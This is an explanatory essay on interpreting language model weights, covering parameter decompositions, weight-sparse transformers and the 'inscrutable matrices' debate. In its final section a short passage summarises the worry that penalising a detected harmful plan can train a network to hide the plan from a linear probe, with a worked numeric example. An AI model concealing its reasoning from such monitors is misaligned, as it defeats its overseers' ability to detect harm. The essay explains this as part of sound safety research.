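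Researchers can avoid examining most of these weights by tracing one prediction at a time and following only the neurons that affect it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for this tracing as sparse autoencoder features, and that the circuits they traced had causal effects. Such a circuit explains how the model handled the texts used to trace it, but other neurons are active and other weights matter on a different text.

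This limits what traces and labels can offer for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Goodfire's agents can already write new texts that activate a neuron whose function they know. Finding the unusual text on which thousands of well-labelled neurons combine to produce harmful behaviour is a different task, and it depends on the weights between those neurons.

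## A language model's matrices split into about ten thousand parts

An MLP is already divided into neurons, so researchers only have to work out what each one does. The weights between neurons don't come divided into units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for such units by splitting the matrices of a small language model into rank-one parts. Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, the company that produced the recent neuron studies, but they did not assume that neurons are the right units.

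Once we drop SVD's requirement that the parts be perpendicular, there are far too many splits to choose from, even for the simplest matrices.

### Many ways to split one matrix

The 2-by-2 identity matrix copies two inputs to two outputs. One way to split it is

```
1   0       1   0       0   0
        =           +
0   1       0   0       0   1
```

where each part copies one input. But the three directions from the toy model of superposition, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), give another:

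```
1   0             [ 1   0        0.25  −0.43      0.25   0.43 ]
        =  2/3 ×  [          +                +               ]
0   1             [ 0   0       −0.43   0.75      0.43   0.75 ]
```

Both splits are exact. Four or five evenly spaced directions would also work, and so would any perpendicular pair, because the two singular values are equal. The matrix's entries don't determine which split is better, so we have to choose based on how the network uses the matrix.

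Suppose the inputs always point along f₁, f₂ or f₃, and the next layer rescales what it receives to a fixed length, so only the direction matters. The three-part split then looks ideal, because each input needs only its own part to produce the right direction. For f₁, for example, the first part alone gives (0.67, 0). The two-part split needs both parts for f₂ and f₃.

However, the other two parts also produce outputs when the input is f₁, namely (0.17, −0.29) and (0.17, 0.29). Their second entries cancel when added, so the total output still points in the right direction if we remove both parts. If we remove only one, the output becomes (0.83, 0.29) or (0.83, −0.29), which is 19 degrees off.

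Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count a part as unnecessary for an input only if they can remove it, wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unnecessary parts. By this rule, the two-part split is the better description because it needs only one or two parts for each input, while the three-part split always needs all three.

### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced an earlier method based on the same idea, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD was designed to split a network into parts that add up to its weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few parts mattering for any one input. A part could extend over the whole network. The paper's hypothetical example is a part that stores the fact that the sky is blue, using neurons scattered over several layers. But each part took up as much memory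 as the network, and the user had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need. APD also estimated each part's importance from gradients, which can poorly predict the effect of removing the part.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, or SPD, followed in June 2025. It split each matrix separately into rank-one parts, trained small networks to predict which parts matter for a given input, and checked the predictions by shrinking the other parts by random amounts. Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, and SPD also worked on some networks where APD had struggled.

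In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then tried SPD on GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active parts. One part in the first MLP was active on "Woods", and suppressing it made "golf" much less likely but had little effect on the basketball sentence. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the association only in the direction from Woods to golf.

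When Bushnaq and colleagues moved to a whole language model, they found that removing parts at random was too weak a test. A few combinations of removals can do serious damage even if the average combination is harmless, and random sampling rarely finds them. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use), searches for those combinations during training.

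### Five penalties

VPD writes each weight matrix as

```
W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ
```

Part c computes a weighted sum of the input with weights v_c, multiplies u_c by that sum, and adds the result to the output. Δ contains whatever the parts leave out. As in SPD, there may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

For every token, each part has an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

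```
m = g + (1 − g) × r,   where r can be anything from 0 to 1
```

A part with importance 1 always stays whole. A part with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear. Δ always has importance 0, so the model should also work without it. Training adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce the total

```
loss = 0.5 A + 0.5 S + 0.0002 I + 0.0001 F + 10,000,000 D
```

The terms are:

- S, the change in the model's output probabilities when r is random
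- A, the same change when an optimizer chooses r to make it as large as possible
- I, the sum of gᵖ over all parts, averaged over tokens
- F, the same sum with each term multiplied by log₂(1 + n), where n is that part's total gᵖ over the batch of texts
- D, the average squared entry of the Δ matrices.

A and S measure the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so that I comes closer to a plain count of the parts in use.

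F is included because a rank-one part can do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed parts that seemed to do one thing when their weighted sum was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, like the two poles of a neuron. I gives no reason to split such a part in two, because the new parts together would be in use just as often as the original. F favors the split because a part that is important for 512 tokens in a batch contributes 512 × log₂(513), or about 4,609, while two parts that are important for 256 tokens each contribute only about 4,099 together. The researchers give an argument from information theory for the logarithm, but they chose it largely by trial and error and admit that they have no principled measure of how simple a part is.

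The importances come from a separate transformer that receives the language model's activations for the whole text. Going by its listed dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million learned numbers, eight times as many as the language model. By the usual rough estimate, training it took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The importances don't have to be taken on trust, because the removals test them, but the computation required is a serious obstacle to using the method on large models.

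### What 205 parts can reproduce

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text, and then split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were used. An SVD of the same matrices would give up to 18,432 parts. On average, 205 parts have an importance above zero at each token.

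The 9,972 parts contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full list is at best slightly shorter than the matrices. But describing how the matrices process a single token takes only 1–3% as many numbers as they contain.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on what one removes:

| What remains | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
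| All the parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The parts after random shrinking | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model had the same loss. Describing each token with 205 parts raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, for which the figure was 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They caution that the two models' training may not have used compute equally well.

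The adversarial test is harder to pass. The researchers let an optimizer search for damaging removals among the supposedly unimportant parts, and measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, removing parts that the method had rated unimportant makes the model perform far worse than uniform guessing among its 50,277 tokens, which would give a divergence of only about 8.

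Perfect robustness would be the wrong goal, though. Suppose 100 unused parts each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so the noise cancels. An unrestricted search could remove the 50 negative contributions and shift the output by 0.5, although no single part has a meaningful effect. To make this harder, the researchers required the search in the table to use the same removals for all 128 texts in a batch. That also makes the breakdown harder to dismiss as a quirk of one text. They expect that much more robustness is possible, but can't say how much is enough.

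### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are the obvious alternative to VPD, at least for MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds for the same model, one that works on a single layer and one whose features can each write to several layers. They then compared the methods by replacing all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active elements, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, whether the elements counted were parts per matrix, parts per MLP or individual numbers.

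Part of this advantage came from the training objective. VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally learn to match each MLP's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final predictions too, the best ones did better than VPD. With 16 active features per layer, one version raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders, however, worked well only on the kind of activations they were trained on, which came either from the original model or with the errors of earlier transcoders already in them. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations with errors, and those trained with the errors did badly on the original activations. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. Some of the transcoders' success must therefore have come from compensating for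 each other's errors, which the original MLPs don't do.

The methods also respond differently to extra capacity. A transcoder given more features tends to divide broad ones into narrower ones, so the number in use depends on how many researchers allow. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD with half, twice and four times the original capacity. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, by a slightly different count from the one above, and had about the same loss. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to capacity. This fits the identity matrix example, where splitting two parts into three looks like an improvement only if one always removes the extra parts together.

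A second check is less convincing. In the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with eight times the capacity, a sign that they had split. The comparable figure for VPD was 2.7%, but VPD's parts had few close matches across runs, so few could have had more than one.

The same problem appears when only the random starting point changes. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine was 0.52 for the directions that parts read, 0.48 for those they write, and 0.28 for the rank-one parts as a whole. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 on single layers. The number of parts VPD finds is therefore stable across runs, but the parts themselves differ. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good splits. If so, a matrix has no single correct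 set of parts, and a claim about one part holds only for the split it came from.

The two methods give similarly readable results. To test this, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a part was important, plus one intruder, and asked it to pick out the intruder. VPD did about as well as normally trained transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

A clear advantage of VPD is that it also applies to attention. In the second layer, one head mostly attends to the previous token, but other heads also do so to some extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both of which extend over several heads. An analyst who studied the heads separately would therefore have described the same mechanism several times. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while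 removing the other query parts had little effect.

### Closing an angle bracket

After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. To find the parts responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues held the split fixed and recalculated the importances for this one prediction, with a penalty on every part they kept. They did this under two rules. The lenient rule scales each part by its importance, so the unimportant parts all disappear together, and it leaves 14 parts. The strict rule lets the unimportant parts shrink in any combination, including the most damaging ones the search can find, and it leaves 158.

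The strict version shows how information about the opening bracket reaches the "v":

1. In the second layer, attention copies information from "<" to "v". This comes partly from the general attention to recent tokens and partly from a key part that responds to punctuation and other boundaries.
2. In the third layer, that information helps to activate query parts that look for an opening bracket or quotation mark. Key parts at "<" match them, and several value parts carry the information that the bracket is an angled one.
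3. Parts in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers then raise the score of ">".

The researchers tested these steps by removing parts from the original model. Removing the strongest MLP part in the third layer lowered the probability of ">" to 0.243, removing the strongest in the fourth lowered it to 0.158, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model still predicted a closing mark, but no longer the right one, and favoured others such as ")". Removing the third layer's attention outputs at "v" similarly lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

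Removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" shows why the stricter rule matters. In the original model, this lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. In the 158-part circuit, the probability fell to 0.021 under the stricter rule's damaging removals, but stayed near 1 under the lenient test, where all the unimportant parts were removed together. The lenient test would therefore wrongly indicate that this step makes no difference.

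The same thing happens after "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Under the lenient rule, six parts are enough to raise this to 0.895. That result is suspicious, because an explanation of a model shouldn't outperform the model. The six parts do so well because the removals also delete whatever favoured other words. Under damaging removals, the probability falls below 0.0005. The strict rule keeps 150 parts, and even these keep the probability at only 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the earlier research on circuits has this weakness, because it tests a circuit by removing everything else in one fixed way.

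The bracket circuit is a good but incomplete causal account of one prediction. The arrows between its parts are gradient-based estimates of how strongly one part influences another. They don't show how a part computes its value from the parts before it, so nobody could use the diagram to calculate the answer without also running the model. Much of the missing computation happens at the MLP neurons, where the effects of many parts combine before the nonlinearity. Early measurements suggest that most parts interact with only a few others there, but the researchers call this evidence far from definitive. They also couldn't work out what one of the five attention output parts in the second layer does.

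### Rewriting an emoticon

If a part has one function, changing the part should affect that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer's MLP output matrix that are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly active on other colons. They changed one of these parts so that the model would predict "o" next and turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

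They kept the direction v that the part reads and replaced the direction u that it writes:

```
old part:  u vᵀ          new part:  −α (o / |o|) vᵀ
```

Here o is the unembedding direction for the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. This part's weighted sum is negative on emoticons, so the edit needs a minus sign to cancel that negative and raise the score of "o".

The edit worked and required no training. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common technique that learns a low-rank change from examples, and added a penalty for changing other predictions. With ten examples, LoRA changed predictions in the text around the emoticons less than the hand edit did, but changed predictions in the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, LoRA changed both less than the hand edit did.

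So fine-tuning is still the better tool for anyone with enough examples. The hand edit is useful as evidence that the researchers correctly identified what the part does, since they predicted the edit's effect before making it. But it is evidence about only one part, and they say they deliberately picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated parts. A part used for many purposes would be much harder to edit without disturbing its other uses.

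### Letting activations choose the parts

Whether VPD works in larger models is uncertain. In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that it did poorly on single matrices from two larger models. They proposed an alternative called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They too start from the fact that a matrix can be split in many ways, and they use the model's activations to choose among the splits.

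ASPD learns a set of activation features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and ties each one to a rank-one part. The part is switched on exactly when its feature is active:

```
output ≈ sum of g_c × (v_c · x) × u_c,   g_c = 1 if feature c is active, otherwise 0
```

ASPD's training penalizes errors in rebuilding both the activations and the matrix's output, so its feedback comes directly from the matrix. VPD instead scores a part by its effect on the model's final predictions, which are many layers away in a deep model.

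Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one attention output matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They also adapted a transcoder to decompose the matrix. They used two tests. The first was an intruder test, on which random guessing would score 20%. The second was an editing test, in which they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. A score of 1 means the edit did no better than removing random parts.

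| Method | Intruder found | Editing one feature | Editing several features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 57% | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| Adapted transcoder | 60% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| VPD | 22% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The adapted transcoder's parts were as readable as ASPD's, so ASPD's main advantage on this matrix is control. VPD did very badly, but this may partly reflect how Cao and colleagues set it up. They used the same penalty weights for VPD in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues warn that results are very sensitive to the penalty on importance, which often needs adjusting for a new model. Cao and colleagues also tried stricter definitions of an active part, which filter out very small importances, and a version of VPD that adjusts the penalty automatically, but neither changed their conclusion.

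ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements. Its parts don't have to add up to the weights, and it doesn't check whether the inactive parts can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested penalties for both requirements but left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. ASPD therefore describes what a matrix does on ordinary text rather than dividing up the matrix. That may be good enough for editing, but it gives less assurance about unusual inputs, where a part that was inactive in training could matter.

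Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, splitting each into 6,144 parts, or 442,368 in total. They chose this number in advance, so unlike VPD's count, it isn't evidence of how many mechanisms the model has. On the sentence about John and Mary, they found parts for several of the known steps, including the detection of the repeated name. Removing one query part and one key part from a head that helps suppress that name greatly weakened the head's attention to the repetition. Other parts were too coarse. One responded to any token that follows a name, but the known mechanism needs a signal for the token that follows "John".

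## Language models trained so that most of their weights are zero

VPD and ASPD look for simple parts in already trained matrices. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models with most of the weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. A person can then follow individual matrix entries from one neuron to the next.

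### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, mostly with eight layers, trained on Python code. Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps the largest entries of each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. The fraction kept shrinks over roughly the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

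If we keep two entries of the matrix W from the first section, we get

```
3   2   2            3   0   0
2   3  −2     →      0   3   0
```

Each output now depends on a single input. The new matrix computes something different, so training has to continue to find weights that work under the limit.

The zeros also make the choice of axes matter. Turning the two outputs by 45 degrees, as we did with W, gives

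```
 2.12   2.12   0
−2.12   2.12   0
```

which has four nonzero entries instead of two. In an ordinary transformer, one could rotate the residual stream without changing the number of weights in use. In a sparse one, almost any rotation would fill in the zeros. Training therefore has a reason to give individual coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, meanings of their own.

These models keep one dense table, which has an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million. It adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current one. Gao and colleagues included it so that the sparse weights would not have to store which tokens often follow each other.

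### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. Gao and colleagues found how one sparse model does this:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so the last token of the string draws mostly on the opening mark. The head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of the mark.
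3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opening quotation mark's attention score is 5 higher than the score of each of ten other tokens. Attention raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the opening mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94% of the weight. If the type signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one.

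The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could find the circuit from the weights without knowing the task in advance. The comparable list for the "John" neuron in Llama had about 800,000 virtual weights.

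The description treats the head's query as a constant, although the query varies a little with the text. Fixing the query at a constant value raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it, so the simplification is good but not exact.

### A circuit that predicts a mistake

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

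Averaging is a poor way to count open brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Longer lists caused the same failure in dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also caused the sparse model to add a second bracket to the list.

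This is better evidence than a neat diagram, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors in the full model on new inputs. But the circuit is harder to find. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They chose three circuits to study closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took roughly a day of a researcher's work.

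### Smaller circuits and a faulty test

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other node fixed at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

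*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) partly confirmed the size difference on English stories. Circuits were smaller in sparse models on two tasks, but on a third only some of the sparse models did better than the dense one. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing the correct pronoun, "he" or "she". The search can therefore build a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

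The search for circuits can also miss what the model does. Drori searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two people of opposite sexes. Many of these circuits failed when both people were of the same sex, although the original model was right 81% of the time. Some nodes responded to different things once the search had removed the others. Bushnaq and colleagues had found the same problem with removing all the unimportant parts in one fixed way.

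Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less accurate. The objection therefore weakens the figure of 16 more than it weakens the quotation and bracket circuits, which Gao and colleagues checked further by hand. Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits do not pass the strictest tests of whether a circuit matches the model.

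### The price of the zeros

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because training can choose among more possible connections. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

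Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from the hardware. AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered nonzero entries don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits built for dense multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help somewhat, but they argue that sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

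They had hoped to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. A year later, Barez and colleagues still call it a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the activations instead of the weights in *Sparse Transformer*. Each MLP in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active on any token. A language model given only a written description of a neuron was right 87% of the time about whether the neuron was active, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. But the sparse model is small and was trained only on children's stories, so it is an alternative to weight-sparse models rather than a larger version of them.

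### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Readable models might help explain competitive models even if they cannot be competitive themselves. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one. They also trained small translators, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's before every attention step and MLP. During training, they ran inputs through the first part of one model and the rest of the other, and penalized predictions that differed from the dense model's.

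The researchers then found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the translated directions influence the dense model's answers, but not that it reaches those answers by the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

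Another option is to make an existing model sparser after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this for attention by reducing the number of tokens that each token draws on. In GPT-2, only about 40–50% of the remaining links matched the strongest links in the original. According to the paper, this is expected because the aim was to reorganize the computation into a simpler form. But it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know how the original model worked.

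*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original weights. It approximated each matrix as the product of two sparse ones, which works because such a product can be dense. For example, multiplying a column of four ones by a row of four ones gives a matrix with 16 nonzero entries from only eight numbers.

Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small this way, keeping 26.8 million nonzero numbers. The loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after they trained those numbers further. A model they had trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed 140 times as much text. Replacing the matrices therefore takes much less training text, but the resulting sparsity is also much milder, since about a third as many numbers remain as in the original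 matrices. The further training optimized text prediction, not agreement with GPT-2, so the adjusted model may compute some things differently. In a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix.

### Can one weight be explained?

A circuit covers the weights that matter for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests whether a single weight has a short explanation that holds across all the text a model was trained on. The tests covered nonzero MLP weights in four models: a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse model and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text.

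The researchers set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed those places, with eight tokens of context on either side, to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. Gemini wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python programs, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

To score a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule holds and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

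```
recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule holds − original loss)
               ────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                        (loss without the weight − original loss)
```

They then restored the weight only where the rule does not hold, and called the result the inverse. A rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and the rule needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass.

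Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.3408, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the rule passes. A rule that always holds would get a perfect score without explaining anything, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim excluded rules that hold at more than half of all positions. A rule that picks half the positions at random scores about 0.5.

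Finally, they tested the best rule on text that Gemini had not seen. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score over ten new samples was reliably high enough.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
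| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share of weights with a single short description as 12–31%. The paper doesn't explain where this range comes from, and it matches none of the columns. Both ends fall between the robust rates and the rates for one new sample, so the range may come from a version of the test with intermediate strictness. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, which are the rates for one new sample. The robust rates are the safest to quote because they depend least on which text the researchers drew.

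Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Part of the gap may arise because individual weights have smaller effects in dense models. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure well. In Pythia, removing any one of the sampled weights changed the loss by less than 0.0001. Among sparse weights with effects at least that large, roughly a quarter had robust explanations. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, but the dense models had few weights with large effects to compare.

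Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have explanations if the count includes the zeros, which do nothing. In a model with 99% zeros, about 99.15% of the parameters would then have explanations, but the figure would be 99% even if nobody could explain any nonzero weight.

Some of the failures may be due to limits on the rules. For one weight, which helps prevent the model from closing a string too early, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83. These short programs could not express rules about meaning or about something much earlier in the text. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

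Where the method works, it can show what some of a neuron's weights do, as well as give a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules link some of these weights to numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech, such as "whispered", also has weights that make it less active on verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

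But each rule predicts only when a weight matters. The rule about *import* and *from* had a recovery of 100%, yet it does not predict which next tokens the weight makes more likely, or how the weight's effect combines with those of the neuron's other weights. By the standards in the first section, such a rule is a well-tested description but not a causal account, which would also have to explain what the weight does.

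## Whether the matrices are to blame

Training a model to keep most of its weights at zero only makes sense if the matrices are hard to understand partly because of their form. People who complain of "giant inscrutable matrices" often assume this, and some want developers to build AI from something else. Their critics reply that any program that knew as much as a language model would be hard to understand.

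### Four claims about the matrices

The list on MIRI's website, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, makes four claims that people tend to run together.

Yudkowsky writes that nobody has any idea what is going on inside the matrices. He adds that graphs of where a layer directs its attention don't help if the question is whether the system was planning to kill us.

He also claims that knowing a system's plans would not be enough. If researchers could see that a moderately capable system was planning to kill people, they could refuse to run it. But they still would not know how to build a more capable system without such plans, and a competitor might go ahead anyway.

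Another claim is that penalizing a network whenever a detector finds a bad thought trains it partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have ones that are harder to detect. Suppose a network represents a harmful plan as the activations (2, 1), and a linear probe with the weights (1, 0) gives this a score of 2. Training can lower the score to 0 by removing the plan, which leaves (0, 0), or by moving it to (0, 2), where the probe doesn't detect it but later layers can learn to use it.

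Finally, he claims that even if we could work out what the numbers represent, we would probably find little that translates into human thinking.

Only the claims about ignorance and alien contents concern whether anyone can understand a matrix. The other two claims would hold even if every row were as easy to read as a Fisherface. Yudkowsky says none of the problems on his list is impossible in principle. He thinks people could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but expects them to have neither.

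"No idea" was already too strong in 2022, since Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had explained a car neuron from its weights two years earlier. But that is far from enough to tell whether a capable model is planning harm. There is also evidence against the strong form of the claim about alien contents, which Yudkowsky made about GPT-3 in particular. Many neurons in later language models respond to familiar things, such as Colorado or the *Titanic*. The models don't necessarily reason with them as a person would, though. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 turns numbers into waves, which is mathematically sound but isn't how people add.

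### Would anything else be easier?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), argued that there is probably no better alternative to these matrices, because general intelligence probably requires a very large number of simple connected units. Distantly related animals became intelligent by adding neurons, and some birds, which need light heads, fit more in by evolving smaller ones. AI researchers spent decades on specialized programs for vision, speech and translation, but neural networks then overtook them within a few years.

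1a3orn admits that this is not proof. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply that evolution did not select for brains that people could read. The animals are therefore weak evidence about whether a readable design exists.

1a3orn adds that if intelligence does need many connected units, matrices are the easiest kind to study. Biological neurons send pulses at irregular times, and just measuring the strength of one connection in an analog chip could be a major task. Byrnes was not convinced by the comparison with pulses, because nobody knows how to program a pulse-based network well enough to try interpreting one. The irregular timing might turn out to be a detail that researchers can ignore. But matrices do have a practical advantage, because researchers can copy a model exactly, change one entry and run it again. Every ablation depends on this.

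1a3orn's most important argument is that models are hard to understand because of what they have learned. People write about a vast range of real and imagined things, so any program that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must represent an enormous number of things. A 2006 proof by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gives this some support. It shows that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be roughly that complex itself. A sequence's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

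But a long program can still be readable, just as anyone can look up a single entry in a long encyclopedia. Neel Nanda agreed with 1a3orn that inherently readable alternatives look hopeless, but objected that the networks' structure also makes them harder to understand, because their features overlap and their representations are often confused or misleading.

The evidence supports Nanda on this point. ARC could not fully explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, even though the task can be described in one sentence. Weight-sparse training changes only the network's structure, not the text it learns from, and still produces smaller circuits.

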